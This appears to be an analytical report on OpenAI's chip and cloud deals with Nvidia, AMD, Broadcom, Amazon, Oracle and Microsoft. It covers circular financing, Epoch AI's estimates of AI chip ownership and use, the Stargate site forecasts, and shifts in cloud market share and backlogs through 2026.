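Nvidia announced the largest of the investments in a September 2025 letter of intent. It planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as each of 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems came into use. That is up to $10 billion per gigawatt, compared with the $26 billion that Epoch AI assumes for a gigawatt's servers and networking. By early 2026, Nvidia had replaced the plan with a $30 billion purchase of shares, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

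Nvidia's exposure to OpenAI didn't shrink as much as those figures suggest. In August 2026 it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for the Ohio campus. Nvidia pays only if OpenAI fails to, but the guarantee and its OpenAI shares together put up to $135 billion of its money at risk. OpenAI still gets Nvidia's chips through other companies, such as Oracle, and the first Vera Rubin systems were due in autumn 2026.

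AMD is much smaller than Nvidia in AI chips, and it offered OpenAI an incentive to use its chips to help it catch up. OpenAI agreed to use 6 gigawatts of AMD chips over several generations, with the first gigawatt due in the second half of 2026. In return, AMD gave OpenAI warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI earns the first part of the warrants with the first gigawatt. Later parts depend on further purchases and on AMD's share price, which must reach $600 for the final part.

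If OpenAI met every condition and AMD's shares stood at $600, the warrants would be worth 160 million × $600 = $96 billion, or $16 billion per gigawatt. That would be a very large discount on the chips. AMD's existing shareholders would bear the cost by owning a smaller part of the company, though their shares would also have risen in price. OpenAI could sell its shares to pay for more chips.

OpenAI's agreement with AMD appears to be at an early stage. The two companies first publicly named a neocloud provider under it, TensorWave, thirteen months after announcing the agreement. TensorWave's 457 megawatts are less than 8% of the 6 gigawatts the agreement covers, and none will run before 2027. Other providers may be installing AMD chips for OpenAI without having announced it.

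Broadcom is to turn OpenAI's own chip design into a product and supply the networking equipment around it. The companies planned to install 10 gigawatts between the second half of 2026 and the end of 2029. Of the three chip agreements, this one could reduce OpenAI's dependence on Nvidia the most, because OpenAI would own the design. OpenAI would still need data centres for the chips. At Epoch AI's flat rate, 10 gigawatts would cost $380 billion, and in their announcement the companies did not say who would pay.

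### Following Amazon's money

The Amazon deal is the easiest to trace because Amazon must report its side to investors. The money moves in six steps.

1. Amazon pays OpenAI $50 billion and receives shares. It records the shares as an asset, so the payment doesn't reduce its profit.
2. OpenAI adds the money to its other cash. It can spend it on AWS, but also on Oracle's services or on salaries.
3. OpenAI pays AWS for computing as AWS delivers it. The two contracts come to $138 billion.
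4. AWS records these payments as revenue. In the third quarter of 2026 AWS made about 39 cents of operating profit on each dollar of revenue. At that margin, $10 billion from OpenAI would add $3.9 billion to Amazon's operating profit, though renting out AI chips probably earns less than the rest of AWS.
5. AWS spends money on chips, buildings and electricity. These payments go to Nvidia, chip factories, builders and power companies, so this part of the money leaves the circle.
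6. OpenAI uses the computing to serve its customers, whose payments help to cover the next bills. If OpenAI becomes more valuable, Amazon may also record a gain on its shares, as it did with Anthropic in 2025.

The $50 billion is 36% of the $138 billion. If OpenAI spent all of it on AWS, it would cover almost three years of payments at the contracts' average rates. The other $88 billion would have to come from OpenAI's customers or other investors.

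### Whether these deals inflate demand

Critics call such arrangements "circular" because the money a supplier invests can come back to it as sales. Charles Fitzgerald, a cloud investor who used to work at Microsoft, made this criticism when Amazon was still only rumoured to be investing $10 billion. He told Fortune that OpenAI didn't have the cash for its $38 billion AWS commitment, so the contract was "a fake deal" or, "more politely", a framework. In *Experts say Amazon is playing the long game* (Roytburg, 2025), he predicted that the real deal would be "much, much smaller".

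The deals can look larger than they are. Adding Amazon's $50 billion investment to OpenAI's $138 billion of orders gives $188 billion, but some of that may be the same money counted twice. The orders are also weaker evidence of demand than orders from a customer that pays with its own earnings.

The other complaint is that investing in a customer adds risk. If OpenAI failed, Amazon would lose both the value of its shares and a large customer, while a supplier that hadn't invested would lose only the customer. Anshel Sag, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy who is more sympathetic to these deals, also told Fortune that the investments "inherently increase the risk".

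Sag defends this financing on the grounds that it pays for data centres and chips that another customer can use, whatever route the money took. Building frontier models costs more than today's revenue can cover, so someone has to provide the capital, and a cloud company that invests in its customer is less likely to end up with empty data centres.

AWS's results mostly support the defence so far. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $46 billion, about $13 billion more than a year earlier. At the average rate of the first contract, OpenAI would have paid about $1.4 billion that quarter, or a tenth of the increase. The actual payments could have been higher, and Amazon has also invested in Anthropic, another big customer. Even so, most of that growth can't be Amazon's own money coming back from OpenAI. AWS had also sold its capacity for all of 2026 and most of 2027, according to *Amazon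 earnings preview* (Bishop, 2026), so it would probably have found other customers for the chips it rents to OpenAI.

The criticism is stronger for the contracts that haven't started. The AWS contract has grown since Fitzgerald predicted that it would shrink, but a larger commitment doesn't show that OpenAI can pay. Fitzgerald suggested checking after two years how much of the headline figure had become AWS revenue. That would be at the end of 2027, when the first Trainium capacity should be in use. The check will take longer for AMD and Broadcom, whose agreements total 16 gigawatts.

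### Bargaining power or several dependencies

Fitzgerald thinks OpenAI set out to play its suppliers against one another. It can threaten to use Amazon unless Nvidia, Microsoft or Oracle improves its terms. The threat works best on a company that needs OpenAI's reputation as well as its money. Amazon wanted to prove that Trainium was good enough for a leading developer, and AMD wanted the same for its chips. Amazon invested $50 billion in OpenAI, and AMD offered it a stake of up to 10%. OpenAI probably could not have obtained such terms while Microsoft was its only supplier.

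OpenAI's threat to switch suppliers is weaker when suppliers have already sold their capacity. If AWS has little to offer before late 2027, Oracle needn't worry much that OpenAI will move there next year, and Amazon needn't lower its price to keep OpenAI. OpenAI has also committed much of its future spending. Its announced cloud contracts with Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, CoreWeave and Cerebras total about $720 billion, and the first three account for more than 95% of that. OpenAI can bargain over new capacity, but it has to pay for what it has already ordered unless its suppliers agree to change the terms.

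OpenAI's suppliers are also less independent of one another than their number suggests. Most of the compute OpenAI was using in late 2026 ran on Nvidia chips, whichever cloud company owned them. Sag describes Nvidia as "pretty preferential" about which companies it supplies. OpenAI can move work between Oracle and CoreWeave while staying on Nvidia chips, but moving it to Trainium or AMD chips means adapting its software. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the most advanced AI chips for Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Google, so a shortage there would affect nearly all of OpenAI's options at once.

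OpenAI is in a stronger position than in 2024, because no single cloud company can now hold back its growth by building too slowly. It remains more dependent on Nvidia, which supplies most of its chips, owns some of its shares and guarantees its largest lease. That could change from 2027 if the Trainium, AMD and Broadcom chips arrive in the promised quantities and OpenAI can run its main models on them. Until then, Nvidia has less reason than the cloud companies to fear losing OpenAI's business.

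## Who owns AI chips and who uses them

Under OpenAI's contracts, other companies own the chips it uses, so a ranking of chip owners differs greatly from a ranking of chip users. At the end of 2025, Google owned the most AI compute, about a quarter of the world's total. OpenAI probably used the most, although it owned almost none. The Stargate sites had little effect on either ranking because only two buildings at Abilene were running by then.

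### Estimating ownership

Companies rarely publish how many AI chips they have, so Epoch AI estimates ownership by starting with the chip makers' sales and working out who bought the chips. Adding up data centres would give an incomplete count, because the 86 sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* hold only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute.

Most of the work concerns Nvidia, whose chips make up over 60% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*. Nvidia reports its revenue from AI chips every quarter. Epoch AI estimates how much of that revenue came from each chip model, then uses the model's price to estimate how many Nvidia sold. It compares the result with Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips, which include the H100, and 3 million newer Blackwell chips by October 2025.

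Epoch AI then divides those chips among buyers using each company's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Nvidia has said several times that large cloud companies provide about half of that revenue, but it doesn't give individual shares, so Epoch AI takes them from analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia. For 2024, Epoch AI attributes 21% of the revenue to Microsoft, 11% to Meta, and 8% each to Amazon and Google.

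Epoch had fewer analysts' estimates for 2025, so it checked each company's share of Nvidia's chips against that company's capital spending. If Meta had still accounted for 11% of Nvidia's revenue, Nvidia chips would have become a smaller part of Meta's capital spending. That seemed unlikely in a year when Meta was building rapidly for AI, so Epoch raised Meta's share to about 13%. Oracle spent roughly half as much as Meta, which would suggest about 6% of Nvidia's AI chips. But Oracle leases its buildings and spends most of its capital budget on equipment, so Epoch estimated its share at 7% to 8%.

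Hyperscalers also pay about 5% to 10% less than other customers, so they get more chips than their share of Nvidia's revenue suggests. The correction is

chips received ÷ chips implied by revenue share = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

where h is the hyperscalers' share of the market and d is their discount. With half the market and a 10% discount, they receive 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06 times as many chips.

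Epoch's researchers count all of Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips up to the end of 2025 as belonging to the company that designed them.

Many of these inputs are uncertain, so the researchers give each a range instead of a single value. A Monte Carlo simulation then picks a value from every range, calculates how many chips each company owns, and repeats this many times. The median result is the estimate, and the middle 90% of results form the uncertainty range. For Google's fleet, the estimate is 4.98 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 4.25 to 5.85 million.

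Two companies' estimated ranges for chip ownership can overlap even when it is fairly clear which company owns more. For example, if Nvidia sold more chips than assumed in the model, all its large customers probably own more than estimated, and their order stays the same.

The ranges don't cover mistakes in the model. In April 2026, Epoch AI's researchers found that they had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, once under Oracle and again under "Other". According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), the error inflated the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%.

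### The largest owners

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The table shows Epoch AI's ownership estimates, with shares calculated from the rounded figures.

| Owner | Million H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5% |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% |
| Meta | 2.3 | 11.5% |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5% |
| Everyone else | 5.7 | 28.5% |

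The five hyperscalers together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. CoreWeave was probably the sixth-largest owner, with about 850,000 H100-equivalents, including chips it had yet to install. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That figure excludes smuggled chips, which could add between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

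Google leads because of its TPUs, which make up about three-quarters of its fleet. It owns fewer Nvidia chips than Meta. Google's fleet grew about 3.7-fold in 2025, while the world total roughly tripled, so Google accounts for much of the hyperscalers' growing share. The increase from 63% may be slightly overstated, however, because the data leave out TPUs from before 2023.

Oracle's share is small for a company with such a large contract. In the first three quarters of 2025 it bought just over 500,000 H100-equivalents from Nvidia, and about half of them probably went to Abilene. Epoch AI doubts the press report that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 chips for the site. Those chips typically cost less than $50,000 each, so the total should be about $20 billion, unless the $40 billion includes other equipment or an expansion. With another $15 billion for buildings, Abilene would cost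 about $35 billion, much closer to Epoch's own estimate of $31.2 billion than to the $55 billion in the press reports. That lower cost would give Oracle more room to profit from OpenAI's payments.

### What the ownership figures leave out

The estimates count rented chips as the cloud company's and also simplify joint ownership. For example, outside investors own part of Colossus 2, one of the data centres xAI built near Memphis, but the estimates treat all of it as xAI's. Other owners have pledged their chips to lenders as security. Epoch AI therefore advises against using the figures to judge what a company's assets are worth. The figures also don't show who would lose money if a customer stopped paying.

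The figures also include chips that aren't running yet, some of which are still with the companies that assemble servers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if chips took three months to go from sale to operation, and 12 million if they took six.

It is hard to date when chips are installed, and sources differ on the Abilene site. The ownership researchers estimated that it had about 250,000 H100-equivalents installed by September 2025. Epoch AI's record of the site itself shows only half that capacity running in late September and the other half running from late December.

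H100-equivalents leave out memory and the links between chips, so they measure the capacity to train models better than the capacity to run finished ones. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. Two companies with the same number of H100-equivalents may be able to serve very different numbers of customers.

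### How much the frontier labs use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five frontier labs had available at the end of 2025 for research, training and running their models. The estimates include chips that a lab had rented but left idle.

| Lab | Million H100-equivalents | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
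| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

The evidence is quite good for OpenAI, which disclosed that it was using 1.9 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this into a number of chips, using the power each Nvidia model needs and the mix of models Nvidia was selling as OpenAI grew. Epoch AI put the chance that OpenAI meant IT power at 90%. If OpenAI meant facility power, it had fewer chips. As a check, Epoch AI estimated how much compute OpenAI could have rented with the $16.3 billion it reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025. The result was 1.64 million H100-equivalents, slightly less than the 1.74 million in the table.

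Anthropic's figure is less certain because it depends on a competitor's estimate. In a memo to its investors, OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of its own. But Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less by using Trainium chips and TPUs. OpenAI may also have overestimated Anthropic's capacity.

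For Google DeepMind, the researchers had to estimate how Google divides its chips:

DeepMind's compute = Google's fleet × share running × share used by DeepMind

= 4.98 million × 0.69 × 0.46 ≈ 1.58 million

The estimate that DeepMind uses 46% of Google's AI compute is partly guesswork. Google has said that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business. The researchers assume that DeepMind's models use 35% of that half, mainly to serve business customers, and 57% of the other half. DeepMind's overall share could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 67%, so it may well have had more compute than OpenAI.

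Meta's figure has a similar problem, because Meta doesn't publish how it splits its chips between its AI lab and the systems that choose posts and advertisements. SpaceXAI's figure is more reliable, because SpaceX has published details of its chips and data centres.

The estimates also count cloud partners' compute differently for OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips for its own customers. OpenAI doesn't direct those chips, and it has earned nothing from them since Microsoft stopped sharing the revenue in April 2026. The researchers probably leave this compute out of OpenAI's total, which it could raise by up to 25%. They include the equivalent compute at Amazon, Google and Microsoft in Anthropic's total because Anthropic pays for it.

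### Why the rankings differ

Google and Meta own far more chips than their AI labs use, because both companies have other uses for them. Google rents many of its chips to cloud customers and uses others for products such as search. Meta uses about half of its chips to choose what people see on Facebook and Instagram. Microsoft and Amazon also have AI labs, but these appear less advanced than Google's and Meta's, and both companies rent out a great deal of compute.

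OpenAI could top the ranking of users because it rented from several owners at once. Oracle alone could not have supplied the 1.74 million H100-equivalents OpenAI used, since it owned only about 1 million and rented some of those to other customers such as ByteDance. Microsoft owned about twice as much as OpenAI used and also rented capacity from CoreWeave. Most of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 therefore probably still came through Microsoft, nearly a year after Microsoft gave up its exclusivity.

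Many chips count towards both the ranking of owners and the ranking of users. For example, Amazon owns about 470,000 H100-equivalents at a campus in Indiana, and Anthropic is presumably their only or main user.

The five labs together used less than half of the compute running at the end of 2025, and OpenAI used between 10% and 15%, according to Epoch AI. Smaller AI developers, advertising systems, image generators and scientific models probably account for much of the rest.

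The rankings can also change within months. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 (SpaceX's older Memphis data centre) and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 alone has about 280,000 H100-equivalents, equal to almost a quarter of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. SpaceX still owns the chips, so the deal did not affect the owners' ranking. Google, the largest owner, has also agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX, starting in October 2026.

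Anthropic is starting to own chips as well. It ordered $21 billion of TPUs directly from Broadcom, Google's design partner. Broadcom aimed to deliver 1 gigawatt of them in 2026, which Epoch AI estimates is about 600,000 chips. They would amount to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than all the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025.

### How concentrated ownership is

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. This is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which reaches 10,000 when one company has everything. For the five largest owners at the end of 2025, the sum is

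25² + 17.5² + 12.5² + 11.5² + 5² ≈ 1,240

A score of 1,240 is about what eight equal owners would produce. Smaller owners could add at most about 120 points if none owned more than CoreWeave's 4.3%. The total would then be below 1,370, and under US competition agencies' 2023 guidelines a market is highly concentrated only above 1,800.

The index is designed for companies that compete to sell the same thing, and these five don't all do that. Meta had no cloud business in 2025, so AI developers could not rent compute from it, and Google kept about half of its compute for itself. The index therefore overstates how many choices customers had. It also doesn't account for the companies' shared dependence on Nvidia.

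The index also leaves out contracts. Suppose Microsoft owned 1 million fewer H100-equivalents and Oracle owned 1 million more, all rented to OpenAI. Microsoft's share would fall to 12.5% and Oracle's would rise to 10%, which would lower the index by 75 points. Ownership would be less concentrated, but OpenAI would be using as much compute as before. Stargate is likely to have this kind of effect, because it gives Oracle ownership of chips for OpenAI that Microsoft might otherwise have owned.

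The same calculation for the five labs' compute use gives only about 325 points, assuming 16 million H100-equivalents were running. This is a minimum because it leaves out all other users, but it suggests that no single lab was close to dominating the world's supply.

### The New Mexico site and later forecasts

The largest Stargate site that Oracle is building for OpenAI is in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) forecasts 5.1 million H100-equivalents of computing capacity there by the end of 2028, about as much as Google's entire fleet had at the end of 2025. Oracle will own the chips and OpenAI will use them. None of the buildings appeared to be operating in June 2026.

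By 2028 the same amount of compute will be a much smaller part of the world total. If the total grows by a factor of g each year from 20 million, the site's share at the end of 2028 will be

5.1 ÷ (20 × g³)

If the total triples every year, it will reach 540 million, and the New Mexico site will have about 1% of it. If the total doubles every year, it will reach 160 million, and the site will have about 3%.

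The likely figure is in between. The total grew by about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, and Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, chip makers would add about 33 million in 2026, 83 million in 2027 and 208 million in 2028. The total would then be about 345 million, and the New Mexico site would have 1.5% of it. Accounting for chips that owners retire would raise the site's share slightly.

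The forecast for the site is also uncertain. The researchers expect almost two and a half times as much computing per megawatt as at Abilene, presumably from newer chips. At Abilene's rate, New Mexico would have only about 2.2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* earlier forecast 4.6 million. But the researchers deliberately chose a cautious completion date, a year later than the one in the site's stormwater permit.

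The table adds forecasts for three other sites, from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026), *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin* (2026) and *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (2026).

| Site | Million H100-equivalents when complete | IT power (megawatts) | Chip owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.0 | 824 | Oracle |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 3.6 | 1,400 | Oracle |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 5.1 | 1,750 | Oracle |
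| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 2.6 | 902 | Oracle |
| Milam County, Texas | 2.5 | 857 | SoftBank |

Oracle's four sites would hold about 12.4 million H100-equivalents, more than twelve times what Oracle owned at the end of 2025. If all four were complete by the end of 2028, they would hold only about 3.6% of a world total of 345 million. Oracle had 5% in 2025, so it would have to buy many more chips for its Michigan site and other customers to keep its share.

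Epoch AI lists SoftBank as the owner of the chips in Milam County, although OpenAI and SoftBank did not name an owner when they announced the site. If Epoch AI is right, SoftBank will own about as much compute there as Amazon owned worldwide at the end of 2025.

### Stargate's effect so far

The ownership and use estimates end in December 2025, when Abilene had about 255,000 H100-equivalents running. That was about 15% of the compute OpenAI was using and 1.3% of all AI compute sold worldwide. The hyperscalers' share of ownership rose by 8 percentage points between early 2024 and the end of 2025, and the chips running at Abilene account for at most 1.3 points of that rise. Chips that Oracle had received but not yet installed might account for a little more.

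If Abilene's last two buildings opened in November 2026, as Epoch AI estimates, the campus now has as much compute as Oracle owned in total a year earlier. But at the recent rate of growth, the world total will be about 53 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2026, and Abilene will still have only about 2% of it. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, which is twice the capacity of the finished campus.

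Stargate is likely to affect whose chips OpenAI uses more than who owns the world's AI chips. The four Oracle sites would have about seven times as much compute as OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. If they open as planned, Oracle could replace Microsoft as the main owner of the chips OpenAI uses, even if Oracle's share of the world total hardly changes.

Other projects could shift ownership away from the hyperscalers. In September 2026 Broadcom said it was working with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to provide more than 20 gigawatts for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. The first $35 billion of financing is for Anthropic. If investors or the labs themselves own those chips, the hyperscalers' 71% share could fall even as OpenAI and Anthropic use more of the world's compute.

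## What changed in the cloud market

Cloud companies report revenue every quarter, so their figures run to September 2026, nine months later than the estimates of chip ownership. After Stargate's announcement, Google gained the most market share, Amazon lost the most, and Oracle gained about one percentage point. These figures don't yet include most of the money OpenAI has promised Oracle and Amazon.

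### Revenue shares

Synergy Research Group, the usual source for market shares, estimates what businesses spend on cloud infrastructure. In the last quarter of 2024, just before the Stargate announcement, it put Amazon at 30%, Microsoft at 21% and Google at 12% of a market of about $90 billion. By the third quarter of 2026, the market had reached $168 billion, 55% more than a year earlier, according to *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026).

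| Company | Share, Q3 2025 | Share, Q3 2026 | Revenue the company reported, Q3 2026 | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (AWS) | 29% | 26% | $46.0 billion | 39% |
| Microsoft (Azure) | 20% | 19% | $33.2 billion | 48% |
| Google Cloud | 13% | 16% | $30.7 billion | 103% |
| Oracle (cloud infrastructure, quarter to August) | 3% | 4% | $7.4 billion | About 120% |

Amazon and Microsoft lost share while growing very fast, because the market grew faster still:

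new share = old share × (1 + company's growth) ÷ (1 + market's growth)

For Amazon, this gives a market share of 29% × 1.39 ÷ 1.55 = 26%. *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026) reports that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Even at 40% growth, Amazon would keep losing share unless the market's growth slowed to about the same rate.

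Amazon's position looks better in dollars than in market share. Synergy's market-share figures imply that customers spent roughly $60 billion more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, with Amazon and Google each taking about $13 billion of the increase, Microsoft about $10 billion and Oracle about $4 billion. Synergy rounds shares to whole points, and one point is now worth $1.7 billion a quarter, so rounding could account for most of a small company's change. Oracle's own revenue suggests that its gain is real, since that revenue rose from about 3.1% of Synergy's market total to 4.4%.

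Synergy counts rented computing and storage, the platforms that developers build software on, and private clouds that a provider runs for one customer. TechInsights' *Cloud Infrastructure Services* adds that the figures include generative AI services. The cloud companies define their revenue differently. Google Cloud's reported revenue includes subscriptions to Google's office software, which helps explain why that revenue equals 18% of Synergy's market total while Synergy puts Google's share at 16%.

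The combined share of the three leaders rose from 61% in late 2023 to 62% in late 2024 and 63% in the third quarter of 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). A year later, their individual shares add up to about 61%. Some sources give a higher figure, such as the 68% in CRN's *Global Cloud Market Share Q4 2025; Google Grows, AWS’ Lead Narrows*. The three separate shares for that quarter add up to only 63%, so the 68% probably describes a narrower market that excludes private clouds.

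### The delay between a contract and its revenue

Cloud companies record revenue as they deliver the service, so Synergy's figures don't change when a company signs a contract or builds a data centre. OpenAI's large payments to Oracle are due to begin in the fiscal year that starts in June 2027, and Amazon's Trainium capacity for OpenAI also starts in 2027.

The effect on Oracle could then be large. If OpenAI pays $30 billion in the first year, that is $7.5 billion a quarter, about as much as Oracle's whole cloud infrastructure business earns now. At the contract's average rate, OpenAI would pay $15 billion a quarter. That is 9% of the present market, but the market has doubled in the past two years, and if it doubled again, $15 billion would be about 4.5%. On Oracle's own timetable, the contract might therefore add four or five percentage points to its market share towards the end of the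 decade. That would put Oracle well ahead of Alibaba, which also has 4% now, but still far behind Google.

Google's contract with OpenAI can explain only part of its gain, since the contract is one part of a cloud business whose revenue rose by $15.5 billion in a year. Thomas Kurian, Google Cloud's chief executive, attributed the growth to demand for both AI and ordinary cloud services.

### Four backlogs

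Investors look at backlog to gauge revenue further ahead. Microsoft reported a backlog of $625 billion at the end of 2025, Amazon's AWS $244 billion and Google Cloud $240 billion. Oracle reported $523 billion at the end of November, more than twice the backlog of AWS, the market leader.

Contracts with OpenAI explain most of that odd ranking. Windows Central's *Microsoft's early bet on OpenAI is weighing heavily on Azure* reports that OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's backlog at the time. If Oracle's contract with OpenAI is worth about $300 billion, it made up more than half of Oracle's backlog. Amazon had only its first OpenAI contract, worth $38 billion, which was at most 16% of its backlog. The $100 billion expansion of that contract in February 2026 was equal to about 40% of AWS's backlog at that point. The size of Google's contract with OpenAI is secret.

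Anthropic's commitments are spread differently among cloud providers. In November 2025, it agreed to buy $30 billion of Azure computing, less than 5% of Microsoft's backlog. Its October agreement with Google, for up to a million TPUs, was worth tens of billions of dollars, which would be a much larger share of Google's smaller backlog. Amazon is Anthropic's other main supplier.

Microsoft's backlog has since grown to $677 billion, according to Microsoft's *FY27 Q1*, its results for the quarter to September 2026. Microsoft no longer gives OpenAI's percentage, but its other figures imply a range for June 2026. In its July call with investors, Microsoft (2026) put the June backlog at $678 billion and said that, excluding OpenAI, it had grown by 25% in a year. A year earlier the total was $368 billion, according to Microsoft's *Earnings Release FY26 Q1*. Even if other customers accounted for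 all of that $368 billion, their part would have grown to only 368 × 1.25 = $460 billion by June 2026, leaving at least $218 billion, or 32%, for OpenAI. OpenAI's share could be at most about 41%, unless it placed new orders in early 2026, because its part was $281 billion at the end of 2025 and it has been using up those orders since.

Oracle's backlog was $664 billion at the end of August 2026, almost the same as Microsoft's. But Microsoft's cloud businesses had $63.9 billion in revenue in their latest quarter, while Oracle's had $11.6 billion. At those rates, Microsoft would work through its backlog in a little under three years and Oracle would need fourteen. Oracle plans to expand to fill its orders, and the comparison shows how much growth that would require.

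A backlog also differs from market share in that it adds up several years of promised payments, so one long contract can outweigh thousands of customers who pay by the month and are not counted in it. Microsoft's backlog, for example, rose by 73% in the year to September 2026, while its market share fell by one percentage point.

### How much of Microsoft's AI business is OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, Microsoft disclosed in its annual filing that it had recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the year to June, a figure outsiders could previously only guess at. Bloomberg estimated in August that OpenAI accounted for more than half of Microsoft's AI sales, and probably around 70%.

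The disclosure supplied the numerator of that fraction, $24.1 billion. Bloomberg had to estimate the denominator, because Microsoft rarely publishes the size of its AI business. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming* explains that Bloomberg started from Microsoft's statement in March that the business was growing at 123% a year. Bloomberg assumed that this rate continued, which gave sales of about $34 billion for the fiscal year. Dividing $24.1 billion by $34 billion gives 71%.

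The claim of "more than half" looks safe, because OpenAI's share would fall below 50% only if Microsoft's AI business had revenue of more than $48 billion, about 40% above Bloomberg's estimate. The 70% figure is less certain, because the $24.1 billion may include money that Microsoft doesn't count as AI revenue. It includes OpenAI's revenue-share payments, and OpenAI also rents ordinary processors from Azure. If $4 billion of the total fell outside Microsoft's definition of its AI business, for example, OpenAI's share would be 59%.

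OpenAI has since become a larger source of revenue for Microsoft. It accounted for $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). That was about 11% of Microsoft's revenue, and more than the company earned from Xbox or from Windows licences and Surface devices together. The quarterly average in the previous fiscal year was $6 billion. If OpenAI's payments rose through that year, they were below $6 billion in the quarter to September 2025 and grew by more than $4 billion over the next twelve months. Azure's quarterly revenue rose by $10.8 billion over the same period. OpenAI may therefore have supplied over a third of Azure's growth, although some of its payments may be counted outside Azure.

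OpenAI's unpaid bills from Microsoft also rose, from $6 billion at the end of June to $7.2 billion at the end of September, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). That is about 66 days of revenue at the latest rate. Microsoft would have to try to recover this money if OpenAI got into difficulty, though the amount doesn't suggest that OpenAI has stopped paying.

Ed Zitron, a persistent critic of AI spending, argues in *Microsoft Disclosures Suggest OpenAI Sales Account For Around 70% Of FY26 AI* that Microsoft has spent more than $260 billion on capital projects since 2022 to "prop up a single client". This is an overstatement, because the spending also serves Microsoft's other cloud customers, and the company says nearly 90% of its $214 billion of cloud revenue in fiscal 2026 came from outside the frontier labs. Customers wanted more capacity than Microsoft had, so it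 could probably have rented much of OpenAI's share to someone else. But Zitron's figures do show that Microsoft has so far sold much less AI to ordinary businesses than its total AI revenue suggests.

### Microsoft's other models and suppliers

Microsoft has been trying to depend less on OpenAI. It has developed its own family of models, called MAI, and told investors in July that its small coding model matches GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks at a much lower cost. It also offers customers models from Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, and designs its products so that one model can replace another.

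Price, however, gives Microsoft a reason to stay dependent on OpenAI while OpenAI succeeds. Shortly after that call, Jay Parikh, who runs one of Microsoft's main engineering groups, told staff to use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by default in GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. He said that using OpenAI's models gets "greater value from our token investment". Microsoft has rights to those models until 2032, so using them more costs it less than paying another developer. Those rights also protect Microsoft if OpenAI fails.

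Anthropic is now a customer, a supplier and an investment for Microsoft. Microsoft put $5 billion into the company and booked a $3.2 billion gain on its stake in the June quarter, according to Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026). But Anthropic was still a small buyer of Azure computing in fiscal 2026. Frontier labs brought in a little over a tenth of Microsoft's cloud revenue that year, and OpenAI's $24.1 billion would account for nearly all of that share.

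Microsoft has become a customer of Amazon, its largest competitor. In June 2026 it turned to AWS for extra capacity for GitHub, the site where developers store and share code (Hale, 2026, *Microsoft forced to turn to AWS to boost GitHub cloud capacity*). GitHub had been moving to Azure, but AI tools increased its traffic faster than Azure could handle. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the fiscal year that ended that month, and its contracts with OpenAI may have left it little choice but to rent from Amazon, since capacity that a customer has reserved is not available to GitHub.

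### Why selling OpenAI's models mattered to the clouds

Large companies usually commit to spending a certain amount on cloud services over several years in return for a discount. Each eligible purchase "draws down" the commitment, or counts towards the promised total, and a customer that falls short generally has to pay the difference. Cloud providers also let customers draw down commitments by buying many products from other companies, within limits that vary by provider.

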